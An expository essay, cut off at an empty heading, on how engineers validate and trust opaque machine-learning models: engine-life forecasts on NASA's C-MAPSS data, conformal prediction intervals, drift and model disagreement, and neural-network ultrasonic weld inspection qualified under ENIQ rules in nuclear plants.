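A forecast of how long a machine will last is harder to check than a flag on a part. An inspector can look at the part again, but the only complete test of the forecast is to run the machine until it fails. Engineers forecast a machine's remaining useful life, which is the number of hours or operating cycles left before it reaches its limit. An airline could use this forecast to decide when to remove an engine for overhaul. Removing the engine too early wastes part of its life, and removing it too late risks a failure in service.

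### NASA's simulated engines

Few researchers have records of real engines that ran to failure. In *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets*, Ramasso and Saxena (2014) explain that machines in service often lack suitable sensors and that owners may be unable to share their data. Many studies therefore use C-MAPSS, a NASA program that simulates a large turbofan engine.

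NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025) has four subsets, FD001 to FD004. Each row records three operating settings, such as altitude, and 21 sensor readings, such as temperatures and pressures, for one engine during one operating cycle. Every engine starts with an unknown amount of normal wear and later develops a fault. The training records continue until the engine fails, meaning it reaches a limit for safe operation. The test records stop earlier, and the model has to predict how many cycles remain before failure.

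*Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (2008) describes simulated losses of airflow and efficiency that grow exponentially at partly random rates. This makes early forecasts difficult. Suppose two engines start with damage of 1 and fail at 100. If damage doubles every 30 cycles in the first and every 20 in the second, they last about 199 and 133 cycles. After 30 cycles, damage is 2.0 in the first and 2.8 in the second, a gap that sensor noise could easily hide. After 90 cycles, it is 8 in the first and 23 in the second.

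NASA simulated engines that wear gradually and are unlikely to be damaged suddenly during a flight. A model trained on this data therefore learns nothing about bird strikes, even if it scores well.

### A score that punishes late forecasts

NASA released the first of these data for a competition, the *Prognostics Data Challenge* (2008), which penalised late predictions of failure more heavily than early ones. If *d* is an engine's forecast life minus its actual life, a forecast that is too long adds e^(*d*/10) − 1 to the total score, and one that is too short adds e^(−*d*/13) − 1. A perfect set of forecasts scores zero.

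| Size of error | Cost if the forecast is too long | Cost if the forecast is too short |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cycles | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 cycles | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| 40 cycles | 53.6 | 20.7 |

One forecast that is 40 cycles too long adds more to the penalty than eight that are each 20 cycles too long, so a few bad forecasts can decide the ranking. In the final results that Ramasso and Saxena list, the winner's average absolute error was 16.2 cycles, larger than the runner-up's 15.4.

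The score also rewards teams for shortening uncertain forecasts. Suppose an engine is equally likely to last 80 or 120 more cycles. A forecast of 100, the average, has an expected penalty of 5.0, while the best forecast, about 96, has an expected penalty of 4.6. One winning team capped its longest forecasts partly to avoid penalties for lateness. A maintenance planner needs to know about such adjustments, because subtracting a further safety margin would apply the same caution twice.

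PHM Society's *PHM North America 2025 Conference Data Challenge* (2025) asked for predictions of the number of cycles until three kinds of maintenance event, and still penalised late predictions more than early ones. That makes sense for engines, but the numbers 10 and 13 are not based on any airline's costs. An airline should set its own penalties, as the plant did when it compared the cost of stopping the line with the cost of a failed bearing.

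### The same forecast with different intervals

Suppose two engines are each forecast to last another 60 cycles, and the workshop has free slots in 10 cycles and in 40. The 90% prediction interval is 50 to 70 cycles for engine A and 20 to 100 for engine B. Engine A can wait for the later slot. Engine B may fail before then, so it should take the earlier slot unless an inspection shows it is in good condition. A planner who saw only the 60-cycle forecasts would treat the engines alike.

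*Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) recommends that planners remove a compressor when the lower end of the forecast's interval crosses the safety threshold, without waiting for the forecast itself to cross it. The study's intervals were wide early in a compressor's life and narrowed towards the end, when the planner has to decide. Its 95% intervals contained the true remaining life in 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8% of cases in three test scenarios.

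The study concludes that the intervals are reliable at each stage of life, but its coverage percentages combine all the stages. If 80% of the cases come from early life and the intervals cover 98% of them, overall coverage would still be 95% even if the intervals covered only 83% of the remaining cases, near the end of life. The planner needs the coverage for worn compressors alone.

### Noise and lack of data

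An interval can be wide for two reasons, which call for different remedies. One is noise (aleatoric uncertainty), which comes from variation that the available measurements cannot explain. The other is lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), which comes from having too few relevant examples or not knowing which model is right.

Suppose the lives of one type of engine vary around their average with a standard deviation of 20 cycles. If an airline estimates that average from four engines, the estimate has a standard error of 10 cycles, which falls to 2 with a hundred engines. Combining the variation between engines with the error in the estimated average gives a standard deviation for the next engine's life of about 22 cycles with four records and about 20 with a hundred. Further records would hardly reduce this uncertainty, although sensor data on why some engines wear faster could.

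In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, Sharma (2025) trained a neural network to estimate the noise along with the remaining life. Apart from a constant, its basic training penalty is the squared error divided by twice the variance, plus half the logarithm of the variance. For an error of 10 cycles, the penalty is 3.6 if the network gives a standard deviation of 5, 2.8 if it gives 10 and 3.1 if it gives 20. The penalty is therefore lowest when the network's stated uncertainty matches the size of its errors.

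On the four C-MAPSS subsets, Sharma's 95% intervals contained the true remaining life 93.5% to 95.2% of the time. The typical error (root mean square) was 16 to 20 cycles overall, but only 5 to 7 for engines with 30 cycles or fewer left. The lower figure is less useful to a planner than it seems, because it covers only engines chosen by their true remaining life, which nobody knows when the forecast is made. If the network predicts 20 cycles for an engine that has 60 left, the lower figure leaves out that error.

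The network's settings cap the standard deviation at about 4.5, which would limit a 95% interval to roughly 9 cycles either side of the forecast. An interval that narrow is hard to reconcile with both the errors and the coverage unless the network worked with rescaled engine lives.

Sharma's method estimates only noise. If an engine is unlike any in the training records, the network can still give it a small standard deviation, because that number is also a learned output.

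### How conformal prediction sets the margin

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval using the model's past errors. It needs only forecasts and outcomes, so it works even when nobody can follow the model's calculation. An airline with 99 spare run-to-failure records could get 90% intervals as follows.

1. Train the model on other engines and keep these 99 for calibration.
2. Cut each calibration record at one point, forecast the remaining life, and note the absolute error.
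3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 22 cycles.
4. For a new engine, add and subtract 22 cycles. A forecast of 60 becomes an interval of 38 to 82.

The rule works because, if nothing distinguishes the new engine from the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true life if the rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%.

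By the same arithmetic, 90% coverage needs at least nine calibration engines, and 99% coverage needs at least 99. With only nine engines, the margin for 90% coverage is the largest error among them. A company with six recorded failures cannot get a finite 90% interval this way.

A planner concerned only with early failures can use a one-sided version. In step 2, the airline subtracts each engine's actual life from its forecast, so forecasts that were too short give negative values. If the 90th smallest value is 15 cycles, a forecast of 60 cycles gives a lower limit of 45, and about one engine in ten will fail before its limit.

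The basic method gives every engine the same margin, which works poorly if errors shrink towards the end of life, as Sharma's did. A normalised version divides each calibration error by the model's own estimate of uncertainty. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.8, an engine with an estimated uncertainty of 3 cycles gets a margin of 5.4 cycles, and one with an estimate of 15 gets 27.

### What average coverage leaves open

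*Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of methods for estimating uncertainty, gives exchangeability of the data points as the main condition for the guarantee. This means that shuffling the calibration engines and the new engine would not change their joint probabilities. Ninety-nine snapshots from three engines would not meet the condition for a new engine, because snapshots of the same engine tend to have similar errors.

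Even when the condition holds, the 90% coverage is an average over engines and possible calibration sets. With a single calibration set of 99, the long-run coverage will usually be between 84% and 95%.

Coverage can also differ between groups of engines. Suppose 80% of a fleet flies in mild climates, where the intervals cover 95% of engines, and 20% flies over deserts, where they cover 70%. Overall coverage is 90%, but 30% of desert engines fall outside their intervals. *Conformalized Percentile Interval* (2026) found a similar problem in a dataset from outside engineering, where all five conformal methods had coverage below the target for the same quarter of cases.

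The airline could calibrate desert engines separately, an approach called Mondrian conformal prediction, but smaller groups tend to give wider intervals. With 12 desert engines, the margin for a 90% coverage target is the largest of the 12 errors, which raises the average coverage to 12/13, or about 92%.

*Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) compared the coverage and width of prediction intervals for how much repeated stress steel can withstand. With a coverage target of 90%, the Mondrian method covered 93.0% of cases with intervals averaging 106.5 megapascals wide. The basic method covered 91.8% with an average width of 97.9 megapascals. A Gaussian process, which calculates its intervals from an assumed probability distribution, covered 88.7% with an average width of 72.8 megapascals. The study finds that average coverage alone cannot rank the defensible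 methods, and that the important differences appear only in coverage under particular conditions.

*A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) reports an interval extending 13.5% either side of the predicted life. The interval covered 95.24% of test cases, with a confidence interval of 88.25% to 98.69% for that rate. Those figures match 80 successes in 84 cases, a test too small to distinguish an interval that misses one case in twenty from one that misses one in ten.

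| Study | What it predicts | Target coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Life of simulated turbofans | 95% | 93.5–95.2% |
| *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* | Life of aircraft compressors | 95% | 93.2–97.1% |
| *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* | Fatigue life of aircraft structures | 95% | 95.2% |
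| *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* | Fatigue strength of steel | 90% | 91.8% (basic conformal method) |

These results are good on average, and a planner could reasonably start with any of the methods. But the interval for one worn engine on an unusual route may be less reliable.

### A forging machine whose material changed

Exchangeability can also fail after a model has worked well for months. In an example from Brintrup and colleagues, a company used a model to estimate when a forging machine would fail, based on the number and shape of the parts it made. The forecasts reduced unplanned downtime at first, but they gradually became less accurate. An inspection found that the company had switched raw-material suppliers and that the specification of the main batch had changed slightly, which put higher loads on the machine.

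Suppose the machine used to last for 10,000 parts, and the new material wears it out 25% faster, so it now lasts for 8,000. After 4,000 parts, the model forecasts another 6,000 when only 4,000 remain. If the conformal margin was 500 parts, the interval is 5,500 to 6,500, and the true figure is 1,500 parts below its lower end. The margin was based on real errors, but they came from machines working a different material.

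Brintrup and colleagues call this concept drift and recommend monitoring a model's input data when changes may not be obvious. Monitoring only the inputs the model used would not have been enough here, because the number and shape of the parts could have stayed the same while their relationship to wear changed. The company needed to monitor the load on the machine, or have the purchasing department tell the maintenance team about every change of material.

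It could also have counted how often outcomes fell outside the forecast intervals. *Out-of-Sample Hydrocarbon Production Forecasting* (2025) uses this check on oil-well forecasts, where about 5% of outcomes should fall outside a 95% interval. The check is slow for a machine that rarely fails. If 90% intervals are accurate, a company should expect two misses in 20 completed lives, and would see five or more by chance only about 4% of the time. But if the intervals covered only 70% of outcomes, the company would still have almost a one in four chance of seeing fewer than five misses. Measuring wear at each service would give an earlier warning.

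Some monitoring software uses the Hoeffding bound, which Brintrup and colleagues mention as one way to decide when to retrain a model. The bound limits how far an average is likely to stray by chance. For 100 independent forecasts with 90% intervals, it puts the chance of 23 or more misses below 5%. An exact calculation puts the chance of 16 or more below 5%, so a company that uses the bound may wait longer than necessary to raise an alarm.

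Once the company detects drift, it can update the model gradually or retrain it completely, and it has to decide how much of the old data to keep. If it averages 90 lives of 10,000 parts with 10 lives of 8,000, it gets 9,800, which is far too long for the new material. Adding the material as an input would let the model use both sets of records, provided there are enough new ones. The company also needs errors from at least nine new completed lives to set a conformal margin with 90% coverage. Until then, fixed, shorter service intervals would be safer.

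### Models that agree in testing and disagree in service

A company can choose a poor model even without drift, because its tests may not distinguish that model from a better one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Those models may still behave very differently under new conditions.

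Their epidemic example shows how this happens. Infections at first grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. Both pairs of values fit the early records equally well. But in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

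D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training. Their accuracies were nearly identical, at 75.9% with a spread of 0.11 percentage points, but the team found it very unclear how such models would handle altered images. They also built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from genetic data. How well a model performed on British patients was only weakly related to how well it performed on non-British patients (rank correlation 0.135).

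Two models could give the same engine-life forecasts for every engine in the training records but different forecasts for a new engine. Suppose that, in the records, an engine's temperature always rises by two degrees for every unit of pressure it loses. Model A forecasts a life of 200 cycles minus twice the temperature rise, and model B forecasts 200 minus four times the pressure loss, so their forecasts match on every recorded engine. If an engine flying over a desert then shows a temperature rise of 60 degrees and a pressure loss of 20 units, model A forecasts 80 cycles and model B forecasts 120.

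Conformal prediction would not settle a disagreement between two models that forecast 80 and 120 remaining cycles for the same engine. If both models have a margin of 15 cycles, their intervals are 65 to 95 and 105 to 135, so at least one interval must miss the engine's true remaining life. Each model's intervals could still contain the true value for 90% of engines across the fleet.

Yardimci and Cavus (2025), in *Rashomon perspective for measuring uncertainty in the survival predictive maintenance models*, looked for such disagreements in C-MAPSS. They trained 19 survival models, which estimate the probability that an engine will last beyond a given cycle and can learn from engines that have not yet failed. They kept the models that scored within 0.05 of the best on the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of engines that a model puts in the right order of failure. The last column shows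 how far these models disagreed about the probability of lasting 250 cycles.

| Subset | Operating conditions | Fault types | Models kept | Average C-index | Range at 250 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.83 | Under 5% |
| FD002 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0.72 | Over 15% |
| FD003 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.87 | Over 15% |
| FD004 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0.80 | About 8% |

Yardimci and Cavus suggest that varied operating conditions contributed to the wide range for FD002. But FD004 also has six conditions and its range is about half as wide, while FD003 has a wide range with only one condition. FD003 also had the best C-index, so a good test score did not mean that the models agreed.

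Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of score. The C-index measures only how well a model predicts the order of failures, so a model that gives three engines survival probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30% gets the same C-index as one that gives them 45%, 30% and 15%. Checking calibration as well might have ruled out some of the models.

Cavus (2025), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models*, measured how many individual predictions depend on the choice of model. His "ambiguity" is the share of cases in which at least one model that performs nearly as well as the reference model changes the estimated risk by more than a set threshold. It reached 40% to 45% on C-MAPSS. Replacing the reference model with any single alternative changed fewer cases. Ambiguity can only stay the same or rise as more models are compared, so it is best read alongside the effect of a single replacement.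 The threshold should be a difference in risk large enough to change a maintenance decision.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses corrections that give up some accuracy to reduce disagreement between models. Consistency matters in bank lending because rejected applicants can object if an equally accurate model would have approved them. Agreement is less valuable for engine forecasts, since the models can agree and still be wrong. As Rudin argues, some of the nearly equally accurate models may be readable. An engineer who could read models A and B would see that only A uses temperature and could ask whether the desert air explains the reading.

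When the models are opaque, an airline can train several with different random seeds and sensor selections and compare their forecasts for each engine. If one model forecasts 80 remaining cycles and another forecasts 120 for the same engine, the disagreement would justify an early internal inspection, even if each model's uncertainty interval is narrow.

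## Ultrasonic weld inspection judged by test performance

Engineers can check a weld inspection system more easily than an engine-life forecast, because they can put cracks of known size into a test piece and count how many the system finds. Nuclear plants judge human inspectors this way, and a few now use similar trials for neural networks that nobody can fully interpret.

### How ultrasound finds a crack

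An inspector moves a probe over the metal to send in high-frequency sound and record the echoes. Sound travels through steel at roughly 6 mm per microsecond, so an echo that returns after a 10-microsecond round trip comes from something about 30 mm away, which could be a crack, the far wall or the edge of the weld. Welds in austenitic stainless steel are especially difficult to inspect because their grain structure makes the recordings noisy. A simple alarm for loud echoes works badly on these welds, so inspectors learn to recognise the pattern that a crack leaves across many neighbouring recordings.

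EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) describes how tiring this work can be. (EPRI is an American research institute for the electricity industry.) The lid of a pressurised water reactor has 60 to 80 openings for the tubes used to control the reaction. Inspecting them produces the equivalent of about four miles of data, and the signs of a problem may take up a quarter of an inch. Analysts go through the data in shifts, day and night, while the reactor is shut down.

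A missed crack stays in the reactor until at least the next inspection, and may grow. A false call takes up an analyst's time, or leads to an unnecessary repair if nobody corrects it. ASTM (2021), a standards body, treats false calls as the less critical error in its guide to software that helps inspectors read radiographs. If checking a flag costs 20 and missing a crack costs 2 million, a plant should accept up to 100,000 extra flags to catch one more crack. But an analyst with that many flags to check would be as tired as before, and would start to miss cracks.

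### Twenty thousand images from three cracks

A neural network needs many examples of cracks, but real cracked parts from nuclear plants are rare and may be radioactive. Engineers can make test pieces with realistic cracks, though these are expensive and usually suit only one type of inspection.

In *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019), Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues got round this by digitally adding cracks to scans. They used a stainless steel pipe with three cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep, made by the Finnish company Trueflaw.

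1. They scanned the weld and placed 454 echo recordings side by side to form an image.
2. They removed the three crack signals, which left a clean background.
3. They weakened a crack signal to imitate a smaller crack, and inserted it at a new position.
4. They repeated this to make 20,000 images for training and validation, some with cracks and some without.

The third step assumes that the strength of a crack's signal matters most for detection, but a real small crack may also differ from a large one in shape. The network could also have learned to detect the editing instead of the cracks, so the team copied clean patches from place to place as well, so that signs of copying would not always indicate a crack.

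The team tested the network and three experienced inspectors on 200 new images, 86 of which contained cracks.

| | Crack size found 90% of the time | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | 3.0 mm | 36 |
| Inspector 2 | 2.7 mm | 917 |
| Inspector 3 | 5.6 mm | 2 |
| Network | 0.9 mm | 0 |

The network found every crack, so its 0.9 mm figure is the size of the smallest crack it found, whereas the inspectors' figures come from fitted curves. The published table is also inconsistent about whether those figures are given at 50% or 95% confidence.

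Virkkunen and colleagues called the performance superhuman. The network clearly outperformed these three inspectors, but in an earlier study with similar images the best inspector reached 1 mm with fewer than 20 false calls. The network had also trained on altered copies of the three cracks in the test. The team acknowledged that three cracks cannot represent the natural variety of cracks, and did not expect the network to work unchanged on others.

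### What finding 29 flaws out of 29 shows

Engineers describe an inspection by its probability of detection, the chance that it finds a flaw of a given size. This probability usually rises with flaw size. A common target is the smallest size for which a trial supports, with 95% confidence, a probability of at least 90%.

The simplest such trial uses 29 flaws of the target size, and the system has to find them all. A system that finds 90% of such flaws in the long run has a 0.9^29, or about 0.047, chance of passing, and a worse system has a smaller chance. Here, "95% confidence" means that a system with a detection rate of 90% or less would pass less than 5% of the time. With 28 flaws, the chance for a 90% system would be 0.052, slightly above the 5% limit.

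| True detection rate | Chance of finding all 29 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 4.7% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 99% | 75% |

Even a good system, one that finds 95% of flaws, will fail the trial more than three times in four. A trial that allows one miss needs 46 flaws to support the same claim. Supporting a 99% detection rate takes 299 flaws without a miss.

A developer can also pass by trying repeatedly. Suppose it trains ten versions of a network, each with a true detection rate of 90%, and tests each on a different set of 29 flaws. The chance that at least one version passes is about 38%. A pass is therefore very weak evidence unless the developer also reports any failures.

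The calculation also assumes that the flaws are independent. If the 86 cracks in the 2019 test had been independent, finding them all would have supported a detection rate of at least 96.6%. But they came from three real cracks, and finding three out of three supports a minimum of only 37%. The supported minimum is somewhere between these figures, because moving a crack to a noisier background makes a partly new test.

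False calls need a separate test, because a system that flags every part of every weld would find all 29 flaws. By the same arithmetic, a system that raises no false calls on 29 clean areas could still have a false-call rate of nearly 10%, or about 1,000 false calls on 10,000 clean areas.

The trial also does not cover other types of flaw, or data unlike its own. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from work at two American national laboratories for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The researchers trained a network on scans of a steel plate with saw cuts, which are cheap to make, and then tested it on a pipe section with fatigue cracks. It missed all 128 cases with a flaw but was still 73% accurate, because it correctly passed all 352 cases without one.

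The plate and the pipe differed in shape as well as in their flaws, so the test does not show that the saw cuts alone caused the poor result. A network trained on the same plate did much better on another pipe section, which had both cracks and saw cuts. It found 262 of 270 flaw cases and made no false calls. An engineer could not have told from the first plate's data which of the two results to expect.

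### Trials in power plants

*Tekoäly tarkastuksissa* (Virkkunen, 2025), a set of Finnish slides on AI in inspection, reports progress on networks for reactor lids since the test with three cracks. Trueflaw developed a model in 2020 and took it to field trials in the United States in 2022 and 2023. The slides also describe an older use outside nuclear power. Since 2019, inspectors of hollow axles at the testing company Dekra have looked only at the places a model flags.

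EPRI, which developed the reactor-lid system with Trueflaw, published results from the first field trial in October 2022. The model had trained on scans from retired reactor lids, new lids and test pieces, with digitally added flaws. The team first ran it on data from the plant's previous shutdown, and it flagged about 5%. Many of the flags came from a harmless condition at the ends of the tubes that the model had not learned to ignore. The team retrained it on site with three files from the plant, and the flagged share fell to 2%.

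On new scans of 78 openings, the retrained model again flagged about 2% of the data, which cut the amount to review from 4.4 miles to 463 feet. The analysts then reached the same results as the plant's ordinary inspection, which ran separately. This is good evidence that the model saves work, but weaker evidence that it doesn't miss cracks, because both inspections could have missed the same one.

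At another American plant, analysts working without a model overlooked or misjudged flaws in several successive inspections. When EPRI later ran the model on the data from those inspections, the model flagged every flawed region, but it flagged 13% of the data in total. Most of those scans used a setup that was uncommon in the training data.

In 2025, the Ringhals plant in Sweden became the first nuclear plant to use such a model in an officially qualified ultrasonic inspection. The Swedish Qualification Centre issued the qualification, according to PR Newswire's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025). The plant's owner, Vattenfall, wanted the model to screen all the data before any analyst saw it. In a blind trial, the model had to flag every flaw in the test pieces before the analysts could begin their part. It did, and every analyst who took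 the test with it passed.

Analysts at Ringhals did not trust the model at first and rechecked all the data themselves. EPRI Journal reports that within several days they were confident it was missing nothing, and in the second shutdown the plant relied on it from the start. The recheck was sensible, but if the lid had no cracks, a model that could not detect cracks would have passed it too. EPRI Journal does not give the number of cracks in the data, and EPRI has an interest in the system's success.

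Elen and colleagues, who had no such interest, tested a Trueflaw model on a different job, finding flaws in welds that join two different metals. The model they received in April 2025 found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three. The 95% bounds on its probability of detection ran from 81% to 99%, so the test could not show that the rate was at least 90%. More than half of the model's calls were false. The published rates are consistent with 37 correct calls and about 47 false ones.

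A newer model found every flaw in the same data, but Elen reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that it also made more false calls. A developer can often raise detection just by making a model flag more, so the perfect score does not show that the newer model was better at telling cracks from noise. The result also doesn't apply to Ringhals, where a different model inspects a different part.

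### How ENIQ qualifies a model

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) gives guidance on such trials in its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026). The methodology combines practical trials with a written technical justification, which draws on physical reasoning, computer models, laboratory studies and field experience. An independent qualification body assesses both.

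The written part is necessary because realistic test pieces can contain only a small fraction of the flaws that might occur. It has to show that the system would have done equally well on the other flaws. For a conventional inspection, engineers can base much of this argument on physics. If a system finds a small crack at the most difficult angle, they have good reason to expect it to find a larger one at an easier angle, because that crack reflects more sound.

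A larger crack reflects more sound, but nobody can work out from this how a neural network will respond. In *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), ENIQ therefore expects the justification to rely more on experiments. The 2026 methodology lists this document among its recommended practices.

| | Conventional inspection | Inspection with machine learning |
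|---|---|---|
| Main support for flaws outside the trial | Physical reasoning and modelling | Experiments and a description of the training data |
| Practical trials | Open trial of the procedure, blind trial of the inspector | One blind trial for both |
| Hardest flaws to include | Those that are physically hard to detect | Those, and types that were rare in training |

In an open trial, unlike a blind one, the inspection team knows about the flaws and has to explain its results in full to the qualification body. ENIQ prefers a single blind trial for machine learning because the test must stay independent of the model's development, and a developer who had the test data could train the model on it. The qualification body therefore no longer receives a detailed account of why the system found each flaw, though the network's developers could hardly have given one.

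ENIQ asks for the model to be qualified no matter how the plant uses it. This applies even when an analyst does the whole inspection and the model only gives a second opinion, because that opinion may influence the analyst. If the model decides which areas the analyst sees, the trial has to concentrate on detection, because nobody will look at the other areas.

The developer must also freeze the model before qualification, so that the plant uses exactly what the qualification body tested. This rules out the quick retraining that worked well in the 2022 field trial. If a harmless condition triggers the qualified model, the plant must either accept the extra flags or submit a new version for assessment.

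Gandossi and Simola (2007), in *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology*, explain that qualification generally ends in a statement of whether there is high confidence that the inspection will achieve what it should. It need not produce a figure such as "90% with 95% confidence", and the qualification body may reach its conclusion by statistics or by judgement. EPRI Journal does not give the number of flaws behind the 100% detection at Ringhals. If there were ten, the trial alone would support a detection rate of only 74% or more at 95% confidence, and support for a higher rate at that confidence would have to come from the written justification.

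ENIQ advises plants to monitor a model's false-call rate after qualification. Clean metal is far more common than cracks, so ENIQ expects problems with unfamiliar data to appear first as extra false calls. This fits the American field trial, where an unfamiliar condition produced more flags. But a rise in false calls would not have revealed the failure of the network trained on saw cuts, which missed every flaw and made no false calls, so a sudden fall in flags deserves as much attention as a rise.

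### Whether a good test record is enough

Qualified models put computational reliabilism into practice. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed this philosophical position in 2018 to explain why scientists can trust computer simulations that are too complex to follow. They argued that people are justified in believing a result if the process behind it reliably gives correct results, even if nobody can trace each step. Grounds for calling a process reliable include validation against known cases, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

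The Ringhals model has some support of most of these kinds. It passed a blind trial, it had been through field trials in other plants, and experts assessed the case for it. But it lacks a long record of real cracks found and missed, which will take years to build up because cracks are rare.

Plants already trust human inspectors on similar grounds. ENIQ accepts that a written procedure cannot fully describe the criteria experienced analysts use, and nobody expects inspectors to explain the brain activity behind their judgments. If a test record is enough to trust a person, it is hard to see why a network must also be interpretable, as Rudin asks of models for high-stakes decisions.

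A second inspector can catch cracks that the first missed, but a second copy of the same frozen network cannot. If two inspectors each miss 10% of cracks for unrelated reasons, and both check every weld, together they miss only 1%. Two copies of the network still miss 10%, and every other plant that uses it misses the same cracks. ENIQ counts the consistency of machine learning as an advantage over tired inspectors. Consistency does help with familiar cracks, but it also means that any blind spot is repeated at every plant using the network.

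In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) goes further than the reliabilists and denies that any system is wholly inscrutable. Someone chose to build the system, set its goals and decided it was fit for use, and the organisation can always be asked for the reasons behind those decisions. When outsiders cannot get those reasons, Kroll blames the power of the people who control the system. He wants policy to require documented design choices and careful validation, and thinks explanations of individual outputs matter much less. He considers it malpractice to deploy a system that nobody has properly validated.

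ENIQ's rules require a developer to describe the algorithm, the training data and the software version, and to show that the test data were independent. If a vendor refused to tell a plant any of this, that would be a governance problem, as Kroll argues.

Kroll is less convincing about complexity, which he also treats as a choice. He points out that aircraft contain very complex systems with strong safety guarantees. But engineers can check a flight control against a written requirement, such as how a wing flap must move when the pilot pulls a lever. No one has written a complete rule for what a crack looks like in a noisy weld, which is why developers train networks on examples. As with the packaging-line model, full disclosure would not show the plant why the network missed a particular crack. Kroll accepts that audits are not guaranteed to uncover how a system works.

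Critics of both positions reply that a test covers only the conditions someone thought to include. Better records of the model's behaviour do not solve this problem. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, propose pairing an opaque model with a readable one that matches it on every recorded case and changes whenever a new case contradicts it. They do not require the two models to match on cases nobody has observed.

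The same year that Ringhals began to use its model, Sweden's nuclear regulator published a review it had commissioned, *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025). The review still lists making models more explainable among the main challenges, particularly in safety analysis. This concern is easier to justify in safety analysis than in weld inspection, because engineers can make cracks to test an inspection model but can't stage reactor accidents to test whether a model predicts them.

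For weld inspection, a good test record can be enough without an understanding of the network, as long as engineers understand the inspection well enough to say where the record applies. They know what kinds of crack the metal develops, how the probe works and which changes would alter the signal. If the plant changes its probe, or a new kind of crack appears elsewhere in the industry, they can tell that the old trial no longer applies. In the saw-cut case, someone who knew how differently a saw cut and a fatigue crack reflect sound would have had reason to run another test first.

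A plant can also keep testing the model during normal use by adding digital cracks to some of each year's scans, much as the switch factory could add parts with known solder faults. This would show whether the model still works on current data, but only for the kinds of cracks that engineers already know how to imitate. To check whether it misses other kinds, analysts would still have to read a random sample of the unflagged data.

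## Workplace experiments with explained and unexplained outputs

A blind trial like the one at Ringhals can show that a model finds flaws in test pieces, but not how people will use its flags in a working plant. People can misuse an output by accepting it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). An explanation is supposed to reduce both.

Few researchers have compared explained and unexplained outputs by testing people doing their own jobs. Field studies in a semiconductor plant and an electronics factory found that explanations helped, but one in a fashion company found that staff did worse with a rule they could understand than with an inscrutable model.

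### From an attribution to a production trial

For *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) worked with Hitachi ABB Power Grids, which makes power semiconductors in Lenzburg, Switzerland. One type of transistor chip made there goes through 200 processes, such as etching and adding impurities to the silicon. The plant handles silicon wafers in batches of 25, cuts each wafer into 62 chips, tests the chips and scraps those that fail.

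The company wanted to know which processes were lowering the yield, the share of chips that pass. It had records of 1,197 batches, with 3,614 production parameters such as gas flows and particle counts. Only one parameter had a correlation with yield stronger than 0.25.

Correlations can miss a problem that arises only when certain machines are used together. Suppose every batch goes through machine A or B and then through C or D, and all four pairings are equally common. Batches that go through A and C, or through B and D, yield 90, and the others yield 70. Every machine averages 80, so no single machine correlates with yield, even though using only the good pairings would raise the average by ten points.

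The team trained a gradient boosted model to predict yield and used SHAP to divide each prediction among the parameters. They then followed four steps to choose what to change.

1. For each parameter, average the SHAP values over all batches, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. Add up these averages for all the parameters that belong to one process, and pick the processes with the highest totals.
3. List possible changes to those processes with the plant's engineers, such as preferring one machine over another.
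4. For each possible change, average the process's SHAP values, with their signs, over past batches that the plant happened to make that way. Choose the change with the highest average.

In the example, each machine gets +5 in a good pairing and −5 in a bad one. Step 1 gives both processes a score of 5, so the method finds a problem that the correlations missed. But step 4 gives every machine an average of zero, so the method cannot single one out. An engineer would have to compare pairs of machines.

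Hitachi ABB's production line was busy and its chips were expensive to make, so the company agreed to try only the two most promising changes. Yield loss was 21.7% lower than the average in the historical sample. The company later used the method on a different transistor chip and reduced yield loss by 51.3%.

### Why the trial supports the causal claim

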